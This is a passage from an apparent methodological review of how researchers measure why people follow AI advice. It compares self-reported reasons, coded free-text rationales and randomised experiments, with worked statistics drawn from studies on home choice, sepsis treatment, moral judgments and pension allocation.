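A participant may also report her reasons accurately without introspection, by remembering a policy she settled on in the first few choices, such as taking the shorter commute unless the kitchen was terrible. Her report would be just as credible as one based on introspection, but it could cover only policies she had deliberately adopted. It would miss a tendency to prefer whatever is on the right, because nobody resolves to choose that way.

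### Choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with a similar design. Participants imagined they were parents choosing a high school. Each made 14 choices among three schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average score on a college admissions test. They then rated each attribute's importance to them from 1 to 9 and stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

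Fourteen choices contain little information about any one person, so the researchers used a statistical model that also draws on the choices of the whole sample. The model estimates how much value each person places on each level of each attribute. An attribute's revealed weight then depends on how much value separates its best level from its worst:

revealed weight = 100 × (value of best level − value of worst level) / (sum of these differences over all attributes)

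If moving from the worst graduation rate to the best adds 3 units of value, and the differences for the other six attributes add up to 9, the graduation rate has a weight of 25%.

In the first study, of 191 participants, the correlation between stated percentages and revealed weights averaged 0.52. Across all four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.54 for stated percentages and from 0.34 to 0.40 for importance ratings. Parents whose oldest child was of high-school age did no better than a general sample. Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that people do not know particularly well what influences their school choices.

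Even someone with complete self-knowledge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 on this test, because 14 choices yield only a rough estimate of seven weights. To find out how high the correlation could go, the researchers simulated one respondent for each participant, using the participant's stated weights as the respondent's real ones. The simulated respondent scored every school by multiplying each weight by the level of the attribute, from 1 to 5, and adding up the results, and it always chose the school with the highest total. The researchers then estimated revealed weights from these choices in the usual way. In the first study, the estimates correlated at 0.79 on average with the weights that had produced the choices. The participants' correlation of 0.52 should therefore be compared with a ceiling of about 0.79, and it is still well below that.

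To see how much the errors would matter in practice, Cash and Oppenheimer also compared, for every choice, the school that ranked first under a participant's stated weights with the one that ranked first under her revealed weights. The two differed in 18% of choices in the first study and in 16 to 21% across all the studies. With three schools to choose from, they would differ about 67% of the time if they were unrelated.

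Cash and Oppenheimer's later paper, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024), makes these results look somewhat better for participants. It applied the method to homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and corrected for the misleading correlations that can arise because the weights add up to 100%, so raising one lowers others. After the correction, the simulated ceiling for perfect self-knowledge fell to between 0.59 and 0.65, while people scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The gap was statistically significant only for homes. A clear difference remained on the practical measure, as stated and revealed weights implied different options in 14 to 17% of people's choices, against 6 to 7% in the simulations.

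Even those simulations set a demanding standard, because simulated respondents apply their preferences with perfect consistency. When 239 participants repeated the home-buying task a day or two later, their two sets of revealed weights correlated at only 0.47. The researchers calculated that the correlation would have been about 0.75 if people had applied their first-day preferences consistently. Stated weights were more stable, correlating at 0.76. So a buyer may know quite well what she generally goes by and still score below the simulated ceiling because she applies it inconsistently.

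In the same experiment, stated weights from the first day predicted 81.5% of the second day's choices, and revealed weights predicted 83.6%. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because almost any sensible weights will favour a home that is better on most attributes. But asking people for their weights apparently predicts their choices the next day almost as well as watching them make 14 choices.

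### Why 0.80 and 0.52 are not rival answers

The 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for homes and the 0.52 that Cash and Oppenheimer found for schools measure different things, so comparing them does not tell us who is right. Morris and colleagues tested, for each person, whether the attributes she rated highly were the ones that had counted most for her. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who gave it a high stated weight were the people for whom it had counted most.

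An invented example of three people choosing among flats shows how much revealed and stated weights can differ. Each cell gives the revealed weight, then the stated weight, in percent.

| | Price | Size | Commute | Correlation within the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 / 50 | 25 / 35 | 15 / 15 | 0.92 |
| Ben | 55 / 55 | 35 / 25 | 10 / 20 | 0.90 |
| Cleo | 50 / 60 | 30 / 30 | 20 / 10 | 1.00 |
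| Correlation across people | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

All three know that price mattered most to them, size second and the commute last, so the correlations along the rows are very high. But of the three people, price mattered most to Ana, who gives it the lowest stated weight, and least to Cleo, who gives it the highest. The same reversal occurs for size and the commute, so each column has the worst possible correlation. The opposite would happen if each person understated price by 40 points and overstated the commute by 40. Every column would then have a perfect correlation of 1, and every row would have a negative one.

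A high correlation within a person can partly reflect what everyone knows, for instance that price usually matters more than the commute. The observers are important to Morris and colleagues' case because they had the same common knowledge and still did worse. Common knowledge does not raise a correlation across people, which depends entirely on how people differ.

In research on AI advice, the two correlations matter for different uses of a questionnaire. A researcher may want to compare influences within one person, such as whether the AI's stated confidence mattered more to a participant than its explanation did. Or she may want to know which participants relied most on the explanation, perhaps to see whether novices rely on it more than experts do. People's answers could be accurate enough for the first purpose but not for the second.

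The designs differ in other ways that affect the scores. Estimates from a hundred choices are much more precise than estimates from 14, so noise lowers Morris and colleagues' correlations less. But Cash and Oppenheimer suspect that making a hundred or more choices also pushes people towards using a single attribute, which is easy to report. Consistent with this, about half of Morris and colleagues' renters used one attribute alone, whereas only 8% of participants in Cash and Oppenheimer's later studies gave any attribute a stated weight above 70%. However, Cash and Oppenheimer's statistical model pulls extreme weights towards the sample average, so it may underestimate the self-knowledge of the few people who did rely on one attribute.

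Together, these studies suggest that people who choose among options with visible attributes usually have a fair idea of what influenced them, but make errors large enough to matter in perhaps one choice in six. Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader review, *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*. They gathered 108 studies of how well adults understand their own memory, judgments and decisions, because officials often disbelieve refugees who cannot explain theirs. They found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they decide, but that their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review summarizes what researchers have reported and cannot settle which side has the better evidence.

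### How far the result carries over to AI advice

Some questionnaires in AI research ask for reports much like those Morris and colleagues tested. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use evidence as well as an AI's verdict, explanation and stated certainty. When they said they had not used the evidence, they reported relying on the explanation 59% of the time, the verdict 48%, the AI's certainty 40% and their own knowledge 27%. Their answers deserve to be taken seriously because participants were aware of all these things, and people were fairly good at reporting such things when they chose homes. However, the home-rental task was favourable to participants in several ways that advice-taking often isn't.

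Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although they did not say that questions would follow. This instruction may have helped a good deal. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) proposes that people often miss their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, just as viewers absorbed in a task can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. He describes the evidence for this as very limited, and he doubts that a simple instruction is enough to make people attend to these processes. Still, if he is even partly right, a doctor concentrating on a scan will know less about how she used the AI's reading than a participant told to watch herself choose. Every group in the 2025 studies received the instruction, so nobody knows how much difference it made.

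Participants also saw the attributes in a labelled table and again in the later questionnaire, so they never had to work out what might have influenced them. AI advice has some labelled features, such as a confidence score, but its tone, length and fluency are unlabelled. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly.

Simple strategies are also easier to report. Accepting whatever the AI recommends is like judging by a single attribute, and people who do this can probably say so. Someone who weighs the AI's answer against her own impression and adjusts for how confident it sounds would find her strategy harder to report. The film study is probably a better guide to her case than the home studies, because most of its participants combined several attributes. Their average correlation was 0.52.

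The most important difference is that the list left out some influences. Morris and colleagues did not ask whether an option's position had mattered. They shuffled the order of the attributes and of the home options, and excluded participants who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This was good practice for measuring weights, but it kept the study from examining position effects, the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had denied. Both sets of results can therefore be true.

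Familiarity similarly affects people without their recognizing it. They come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but Morris notes that they typically deny this and credit some irrelevant property of the thing instead. An AI recommendation could work the same way if merely seeing an answer on the screen makes it seem more plausible. A participant could then accurately report how she weighed the symptoms, even though the recommendation had changed how she saw each one. No one in the home or film studies received a recommendation, so their accuracy doesn't show whether people notice such a change. A relevant test, suggested by Morris and colleagues, would be to use subtle visual cues known to alter how people choose and see whether participants can report the change.

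The closest thing to advice in any of these experiments is a school rating. In the last of their school studies, Cash and Oppenheimer showed 801 participants a grade from A+ to F for each school, supposedly from a new website called *The Cash Report*. In all four versions of the experiment, the grade counted for more in participants' choices than they said it had. The average weight revealed by their choices was between 12 and 17%, while the average weight they reported was between 6 and 12%.

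If people underreport their reliance on AI advice in the same way, questionnaires will underestimate its influence. The size of the gap is uncertain because the method tends to exaggerate small weights. It measures the distance between an attribute's best and worst levels, so random variation gives even an ignored attribute some weight, and the model then pulls low estimates up towards the sample average. Some gap would probably have appeared even if everyone had reported perfectly. The grade also only gave participants another fact about each school, whereas most AI advice tells people which option to choose.

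## The view that AI studies cannot do without participants' rationales

Researchers can compare stated and revealed weights only for features they thought to list. Participants may have been thinking about something else, and the simplest way to find out is to let them answer in their own words. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, defend this practice in economics, where it has become more common. Researchers don't need to know the possible answers before asking an open question, and the question doesn't suggest any to the participant, as ready-made options do. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that even the order of such options can influence which one a person picks.

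Haaland and colleagues accept Nisbett and Wilson's point that people sometimes make up reasons afterwards, but reply that people can often describe the essentials of how they decided, citing Morris and colleagues among others. They add that even a rationalization shows how someone interprets her own behaviour. That is true, but it is little help to a researcher who wants to know what caused the behaviour. Better support comes from a study they describe in which an AI system interviewed 385 people about why they did not invest in the stock market. In a follow-up, the factors people had mentioned predicted their economic behaviour eight months later. Reasons invented on the spot would be unlikely to predict later behaviour, although a factor can predict behaviour without causing it.

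Open answers can also reveal that participants understood a task differently from the researchers. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid a dollar more. In one study, 45% of people took only Box B, or 42% if they had chatted with the AI first, compared with 15% when a random generator filled the box. Naito and Shirado infer that many people treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, and so expected to find $3 in Box B if they took only that box.

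Three of the six quoted explanations from people who took only Box B describe an attempt to outwit the AI. These participants expected it to predict the cautious choice, both boxes, so they did the opposite. Under the rules, that prediction would have left Box B empty, so they should have expected to get nothing. All of them had passed a comprehension check. They made the same choice as people who trusted the AI to foresee what they would do, and only their written explanations distinguish the two groups. The quotations are illustrations, so they do not show how common the mistake was, but a follow-up study could ask all participants what they expected to find in the box.

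Rating scales miss such differences too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. One participant said she checked whether the AI's decision fitted the evidence and trusted the AI less if it did not, so her trust was partly a result of evaluating the advice. A researcher who had only the ratings might conclude that trust led some participants to accept the advice, and would have no reason to consider that the evaluation might have come first.

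### What physicians' comments added to the sepsis experiment

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States four to six difficult cases each, based on real patients. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans combining decisions about fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI system estimated the risk of 12 of these plans from the death rate among similar past patients. It did not cover the others, which were conditional, such as starting a vasopressor only if fluids fail to help.

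Each physician saw the AI's output in one of three formats: a single Recommended Treatment, two or three Options to Consider, or one to three Options to Avoid. One randomly selected case came without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient was rated higher. The table's last column shows how often physicians would have chosen an optimal plan if they had always followed the advice.

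| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference in decision quality was between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid, and no format was clearly better than no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself (56.3% versus 31.8%). They did so without ignoring it, choosing the AI's plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among physicians without advice.

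Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call advice adaptation. They looked at how often physicians chose a plan one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor decision. When the recommendation was good, physicians with advice chose these neighbouring plans less often than those without it (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%). The second difference alone could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two differences is statistically clear. With poor advice, the neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new data.

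The researchers suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. But a physician who simply averages her own plan and the AI's will also end up near the recommendation, without having thought any harder about the patient. If the best plan happens to lie between the two, she will seem to have spotted the AI's error. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone which of these happened, so they also drew on what physicians said.

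At the end of the study, 158 physicians left 353 comments. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it, and five of the seven had seen the Recommended Treatment. This is weak evidence that the format mattered, because if each format were equally likely to produce such a comment, at least five of the seven would come from any one group about 14% of the time.

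The checklist gave somewhat firmer support. After each case, physicians could tick any of eight ways the AI had influenced their thinking, a list the researchers had drawn from their earlier work. Those who saw the Recommended Treatment were more likely to say that it had made them second-guess their plan, and more likely to say that it had given them an initial plan. They were also more likely to say that it had made them reassess the patient, the item closest to what the seven comments describe, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The item about an initial plan suggests that physicians may also reach a neighbouring plan by starting from the AI's recommendation and adjusting it.

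The comments were more valuable for the ideas they contained about factors the experiment did not vary. One of the physicians who reported thinking harder explained, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If that feeling is what helped, the content of the recommendation may matter less than the expectation of comparison. A researcher could test this by telling only some physicians that someone will compare their choices with the AI's. Six people, five of them in the Options to Consider group, were confused or uncomfortable when the AI offered very different treatments. Another 22 wrote that decisions depend on further details, such as bedside assessments, so written cases may not represent real patients well.

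### True reports of false beliefs

A person can report her reason correctly even when the belief behind it is wrong. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied why people use AI for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56 or thinking of another word for "enjoy". They asked one sample to predict how long such tasks would take, and timed another sample doing them either alone or with a chatbot.

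| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed roughly correctly but expected the AI to take half as long as it did. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower. They spent much of their time writing prompts.

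In another of the studies, 592 people could choose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks, and then explained their choice. Many who had used it wrote that it was quicker. A participant who says this may be giving her true reason even if the chatbot was not quicker. Researchers should read "because it was faster" as "because I thought it was faster", and use other evidence to establish how fast it was. Yu and colleagues compared averages for different people, so they cannot show that any particular participant was wrong. A slow typist, for example, may have saved time by copying the task into the chatbot.

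They conclude that beliefs about time and effort directly drove people's decisions to use AI, but their evidence does not quite establish this. People who agreed more strongly that working alone was faster used AI less, but they gave these ratings after choosing and may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice. A better test would be to correct the belief by showing people the real times. If they kept using the chatbot just as often, speed probably did not drive their decisions.

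In the same experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some people to do two earlier tasks with AI and others to do them alone. This raised the first group's later use of AI. They used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the second group. Some participants named something like this influence, for example by writing that they were already using the chatbot. People do sometimes report habit as their reason, even when they could give a more respectable one.

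### How free text becomes data

Before researchers can count reasons, they have to decide which answers give the same reason. They usually write a codebook that defines each theme and gives example answers. The themes can come from a theory the researchers want to test or from reading the answers. Haaland and colleagues recommend that coders work without knowing the hypothesis or which version of the experiment a participant saw, since either could affect how they read an ambiguous sentence.

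Small decisions in a codebook can change the results. Sivaraman and colleagues counted two themes separately, with seven physicians finding the AI helpful for rethinking the case and 12 finding it helpful for reconsidering their plan. Merging the themes would give between 12 and 19 physicians, depending on how many had said both. Individual answers can also be hard to code. Naito and Shirado quote someone who reasoned that the AI had already settled the outcome, so she could use more mobile data without losing a discount. They present this as accepting the AI's authority to predict. Another coder might read it as treating her choice as independent of the prediction, which is the opposite way of reasoning in their framework.

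To see how much depends on the coder, researchers can have two people code the same answers, typically for 10 to 25% of the data. The simple percentage of matching decisions is misleading when a theme is rare. Suppose that two coders read the comments of 158 physicians, each finds the theme "made me think harder" in seven of them, and they agree on only four of the seven. They still agree about 152 of the 158 physicians, or 96%, because nearly everyone lacks the theme. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

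kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each assigned the theme to seven people at random, they would agree about 91.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.962 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement this low is a poor basis for comparing five physicians in one group with two in another.

Some qualitative researchers do not want a measure of agreement between coders. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats themes as the researcher's interpretations and does not require several coders to reach the same result. One researcher coded students' written reasons and the others questioned her interpretations. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but the exact counts it produces deserve less weight.

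Language models now make it cheap to code thousands of answers. Haaland and colleagues report that the results are often very similar to human coding, based on models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since overtaken. They advise checking a random subset against careful human coding with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

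F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model replaced the second coder in the example, its precision, recall and F1 score would all be 4/7, or about 0.57. A researcher should calculate the score for each theme, because a high average can hide poor performance on a rare theme that her argument depends on. She should also read some of the answers herself. In the stock market interviews, a model proposed a coding scheme that looked reasonable, but the researchers found a much richer one by reading the transcripts.

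### Why mentions do not measure influence

However well researchers code the answers, the frequency of a theme measures how many people mentioned something, not how much it influenced anyone. None of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, which had a large effect. In the sepsis experiment, one of the two most common themes was that advice on what not to do is less helpful than advice on what to do. All 23 physicians who said so had seen the Options to Avoid, but this group's decisions were not significantly worse than those of physicians without advice. The comments show that the format was unpopular, which a hospital would want to know, but they don't measure its effect on treatment.

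A rare theme is equally hard to interpret. Only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder, but others may have had the same experience and chosen to write about its poor advice instead. People tend to mention what is on their mind and what they think the researcher doesn't already know.

Yu and colleagues' results show another problem with counting reasons. People who used AI and people who did not both said that they had chosen the faster method. A researcher who coded all these answers as "time savings" would find a very common reason that doesn't distinguish the two groups. The groups differed in which method they believed was faster, so the codebook would need to record that as well.

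Counts are more useful as a measure of attention, and many economists use them this way. Suppose a researcher shows the AI's accuracy to a random half of her participants, and 30% of that half mention accuracy, compared with 10% of the rest. This is good evidence that the display made people think about accuracy. To find out whether thinking about it changed their decisions, she must compare the two groups' decisions.

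### Who answers, and what they are willing to say

In the sepsis experiment, 70 of the 228 physicians left no comment. The seven who reported thinking harder are 3% of the sample, but if all 70 had the same experience, the true share would be at least 34%. This assumption is extreme, but the comments don't rule it out. People who skip open questions can also differ from those who answer. One study that Haaland and colleagues cite found that age, employment and race were related to whether people responded.

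Requiring participants to give reasons gets answers from more of them, but those answers don't necessarily show why they made their decisions. Tao and colleagues required students to justify each decision to accept or reject an AI's suggestions on their writing. Some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion they saw. Others repeated benefits listed by the AI, such as better flow. This is a particular problem for research on AI advice, because participants who have just read an AI's explanation can repeat it as their own reason. They may do so because it persuaded them or because they had to write something.

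Participants may also prefer reasons that make them look good. One person in the simple-task experiment said that using AI felt like cheating. Someone who feels that way but uses it anyway has a motive to write that it saved time, and a physician may not want to write that she accepted a recommendation because she was tired. An open question at least doesn't offer a list of respectable answers. Asking participants at the end what they think the study was testing also helps identify those who may have been trying to give the expected answer.

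### Whether asking changes the decision

Haaland and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons on the same screen as the decision, or even before it, to keep them from inventing reasons afterwards. They warn that this may make people deliberate more. Having participants speak aloud while they decide raises the same concern.

Tao and colleagues' experiment shows how large the effect can be. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from an AI model, four designed to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and cited fictitious references. A random group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief justification each time.

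| | Decision only | Decision with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The small rise for sound suggestions was not statistically significant, so the requirement made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones rather than just more suspicious of everything. Yet many of the reasons they wrote were poor. The most common justification for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Having to write something may have slowed students down enough to notice problems, even when they wrote down little of that thinking. The experiment measured the effect of the requirement as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of writing from that of the extra time.

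This fits earlier work on cognitive forcing, which means making people engage with a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced overreliance on AI compared with only showing explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

A teacher or hospital may ask people for reasons in order to change their behaviour, but that change is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know how people normally use AI advice. If Tao and colleagues had required every student to give reasons, they would have found that students accept 41% of flawed suggestions, when students who are not asked for reasons accept 65%. The written reasons would also have come from people who were deciding more carefully than usual.

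Asking for reasons after a decision can't change that decision, but it can influence later ones. In the sepsis experiment, the checklist after each case reminded physicians that an AI might make them second-guess a plan. All three groups saw the checklist, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them on its own, but it may have encouraged everyone to reconsider. Researchers can save their questions until after the final decision, though participants' answers will then rely more on memory. If researchers need reasons for every case, they can question a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' decisions to estimate how much the questions changed them.

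## The view that causes must be found by varying the advice

Researchers can compare random halves of a sample to measure the effects of many things besides a questionnaire. In a manipulated-feature experiment, they randomly vary a feature of the advice or the task and measure how decisions change, so they can find out what influenced people without asking them. Nisbett and Wilson used experiments of this kind to show that stated reasons can be wrong, and anyone persuaded by them will want to study AI advice in the same way.

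### Why random assignment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an explanation makes people follow an AI's advice. The explanation's effect on a participant is the difference between the decision she would make with it and the one she would make without it. Nobody can observe both decisions, because she decides only once.

Random assignment solves the problem for averages. A coin toss doesn't depend on how trusting, tired or expert a participant is, so in a large sample the people who see the explanation are otherwise much like the people who don't. The second group shows how the first would have decided without it:

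average effect = follow rate with the feature − follow rate without it

The follow rate here counts all agreement with the advice, including from people who would have made the same decision anyway. Both groups contain about the same share of such people, so they cancel out when the groups are compared. The estimate also doesn't depend on whether participants are right about their reasons. It would be biased if participants chose whether to open the explanation, since those who opened it may already have had more doubts.

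One experiment can test two features at once. Here is an invented example in which the researcher varies both the explanation and the adviser's label:

| Follow rate | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as human | 50% | 58% |
| Labelled as AI | 52% | 60% |

The explanation adds 8 percentage points under either label, and the AI label adds 2 points with or without an explanation. The precision of these estimates depends on the sample size. With 100 people in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 400 in each cell, it runs from about 3 to 13. The interval for the label's effect is then about −3 to 7, so the researcher would report no significant effect, although the label could still add nearly as much as the 8 points estimated for the explanation.

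### Varying many features at once

AI advice has many features, and a conjoint experiment varies all of them at once. Participants choose between options or rate them, and every attribute of each option is set at random. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out which causal effects it can identify.

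In one of their examples, 311 people each made six choices between two fictional presidential candidates who varied in eight attributes, such as age, religion and income. The attributes can combine into 186,624 different candidates, so most of them never appeared, and comparing particular candidates is hopeless. Hainmueller and colleagues instead proposed the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes from level a to level b, averaged over everything else that varies:

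average marginal component effect = sum over all settings s of [P(chosen with b, s) − P(chosen with a, s)] × share of s

A setting s is one combination of the option's other attributes and the attributes of its rival. In the two-by-two example there is no rival and only the label can differ, so the explanation's effect is 8 × ½ + 8 × ½ = 8 points. If the follow rate for explained AI advice were 70% rather than 60%, the explanation would add 8 points to human advice and 18 to AI advice, and the average would be 13. If four fifths of the advice also carried the AI label, instead of half, the average would be 16. An average marginal effect is therefore always an average over a particular mix of features. Researchers can choose a realistic mix, but they should say which one they used.

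The method doesn't require a theory of how people decide, because the average marginal effect means the same thing whether people add up all the attributes, go by one, or take the first option that seems good enough. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had to work out which of six decision strategies each renter had used before they could estimate the weights.

The method also assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones. This is doubtful for AI advice, since someone who has just seen the AI make a silly mistake may distrust its next recommendation. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing the first choice with later ones. Another assumption is that an option's position makes no difference. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who tended to prefer the stockings on the right, would have violated it. Researchers can check for this by comparing effects across positions.

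### Whether the argument is what persuades

Someone who takes a chatbot's advice might well say they did so because it made a good argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this reason directly in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice came with or without several sentences of argument, and the page attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", though ChatGPT wrote it in every case. The analysis covers 1,269 people.

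| Share who thought pushing was right | Advised for | Advised against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Nobody judged the case without advice, but the last column still measures the advice's influence because it compares people who received opposite recommendations. The advice had a large effect on judgments, while the argument had no significant effect in any of the four comparisons.

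A non-significant result is weak evidence by itself, but the data also limit how large the effect could plausibly be. Averaged over the two advisers, the gap was 6.5 points smaller with an argument than without one. The 95% interval, calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes, runs from roughly 16 points smaller to 3 points larger. The argument may have had no effect or even reduced the advice's influence, but it is unlikely to have increased it much. This is fairly strong evidence against "it made a good argument" as a general explanation of why these people followed the advice.

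The same check makes another null result seem less secure. Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's influence was about the same as the moral advisor's, because they found no significant difference when they tested advice for and advice against separately. When the two directions are combined, advice labeled as ChatGPT's moved people about 9.5 points less than advice labeled as the moral advisor's, with an interval of roughly 0 to 19, so the label may well have mattered.

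Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so the advice may have less influence on less attentive readers. They also used only one argument for each side, written by the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, and a better argument might persuade more people.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides much less conclusive evidence on written rationales. The experiment involved 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Each person divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio, and could then revise the allocation. A simulation of the final portfolio's returns determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won. Half of the participants received an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half received a conservative one from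 GPT-4o. Participants weren't told which model had produced the advice, so the comparison concerns the recommendations rather than the models' reputations. A random half of each group also saw a short paragraph explaining the portfolio.

Choi and colleagues measured influence as pass-through, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that shows up in people's final portfolios. For example, the aggressive portfolio put 60% into high-risk products and the conservative one 20%. People who saw the aggressive one ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in these products than people who saw the conservative one, about a third of the 40-point gap. Across all eleven products, the pass-through was 0.368 (95% interval 0.303 to 0.433).

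This measure avoids a weakness of the weight of advice, which treats a person's first answer as what she would have decided without advice. If people tend to revise their portfolios on a second look, they will do so in both groups, so comparing the groups removes that effect.

Pass-through was 0.412 with the paragraph and 0.324 without it. The difference of 0.089 was not significant (p = 0.18), but its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.22. At the top of that range, the paragraph would have increased the influence of the advice by two thirds. The experiment showed that the recommendation had an effect, but it was too small to determine whether the rationale in the paragraph had one too.

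Mishra and colleagues also varied whether the AI explained its assessment of used-car prices, and in their experiment explanations did increase adherence. The results might differ because car buyers can check an explanation against the photographs and specifications, whereas people facing the trolley problem have no facts to check. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

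Bayes factors are another way to report a null result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants chatted with an AI model or another participant, or received no advice. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

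| | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human adviser | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was significant. The Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one, given an assumption about how large effects tend to be. It was 5.21 for the AI against the human adviser, so the data were about five times as probable if the type of adviser made no difference as if it did. It was only 2.37 for the AI against no advice, which is weak evidence of no effect. The reported statistics are consistent with the AI having reduced donations by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice.

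### Being watched

Experiments can also test influences that people might be reluctant to mention. In the sepsis study, one physician wrote that the AI felt like someone watching and judging. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had varied a similar influence. He paid 220 people in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate, and could switch to it. One randomly chosen round determined whether they earned a $5 bonus, so switching was in their financial interest whenever the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

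Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear about the bonus. A random half learned in advance that the researcher would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average.

| | Without review | Change with review | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI, all rounds | 44.0% | −4.5 points | 2.1 |
| Switched to the AI, rounds where it disagreed | 78.7% | −6.9 points | 2.6 |
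| Final answer correct | 80.9% | −2.7 points | 1.1 |

The effect on switching when the AI disagreed was between 2 and 12 points, using a rough 95% interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate. First answers were about equally accurate in both groups, which suggests that the review affected how people treated the advice rather than how hard they tried beforehand. Almog calculates that when people kept their own answer instead of the AI's, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

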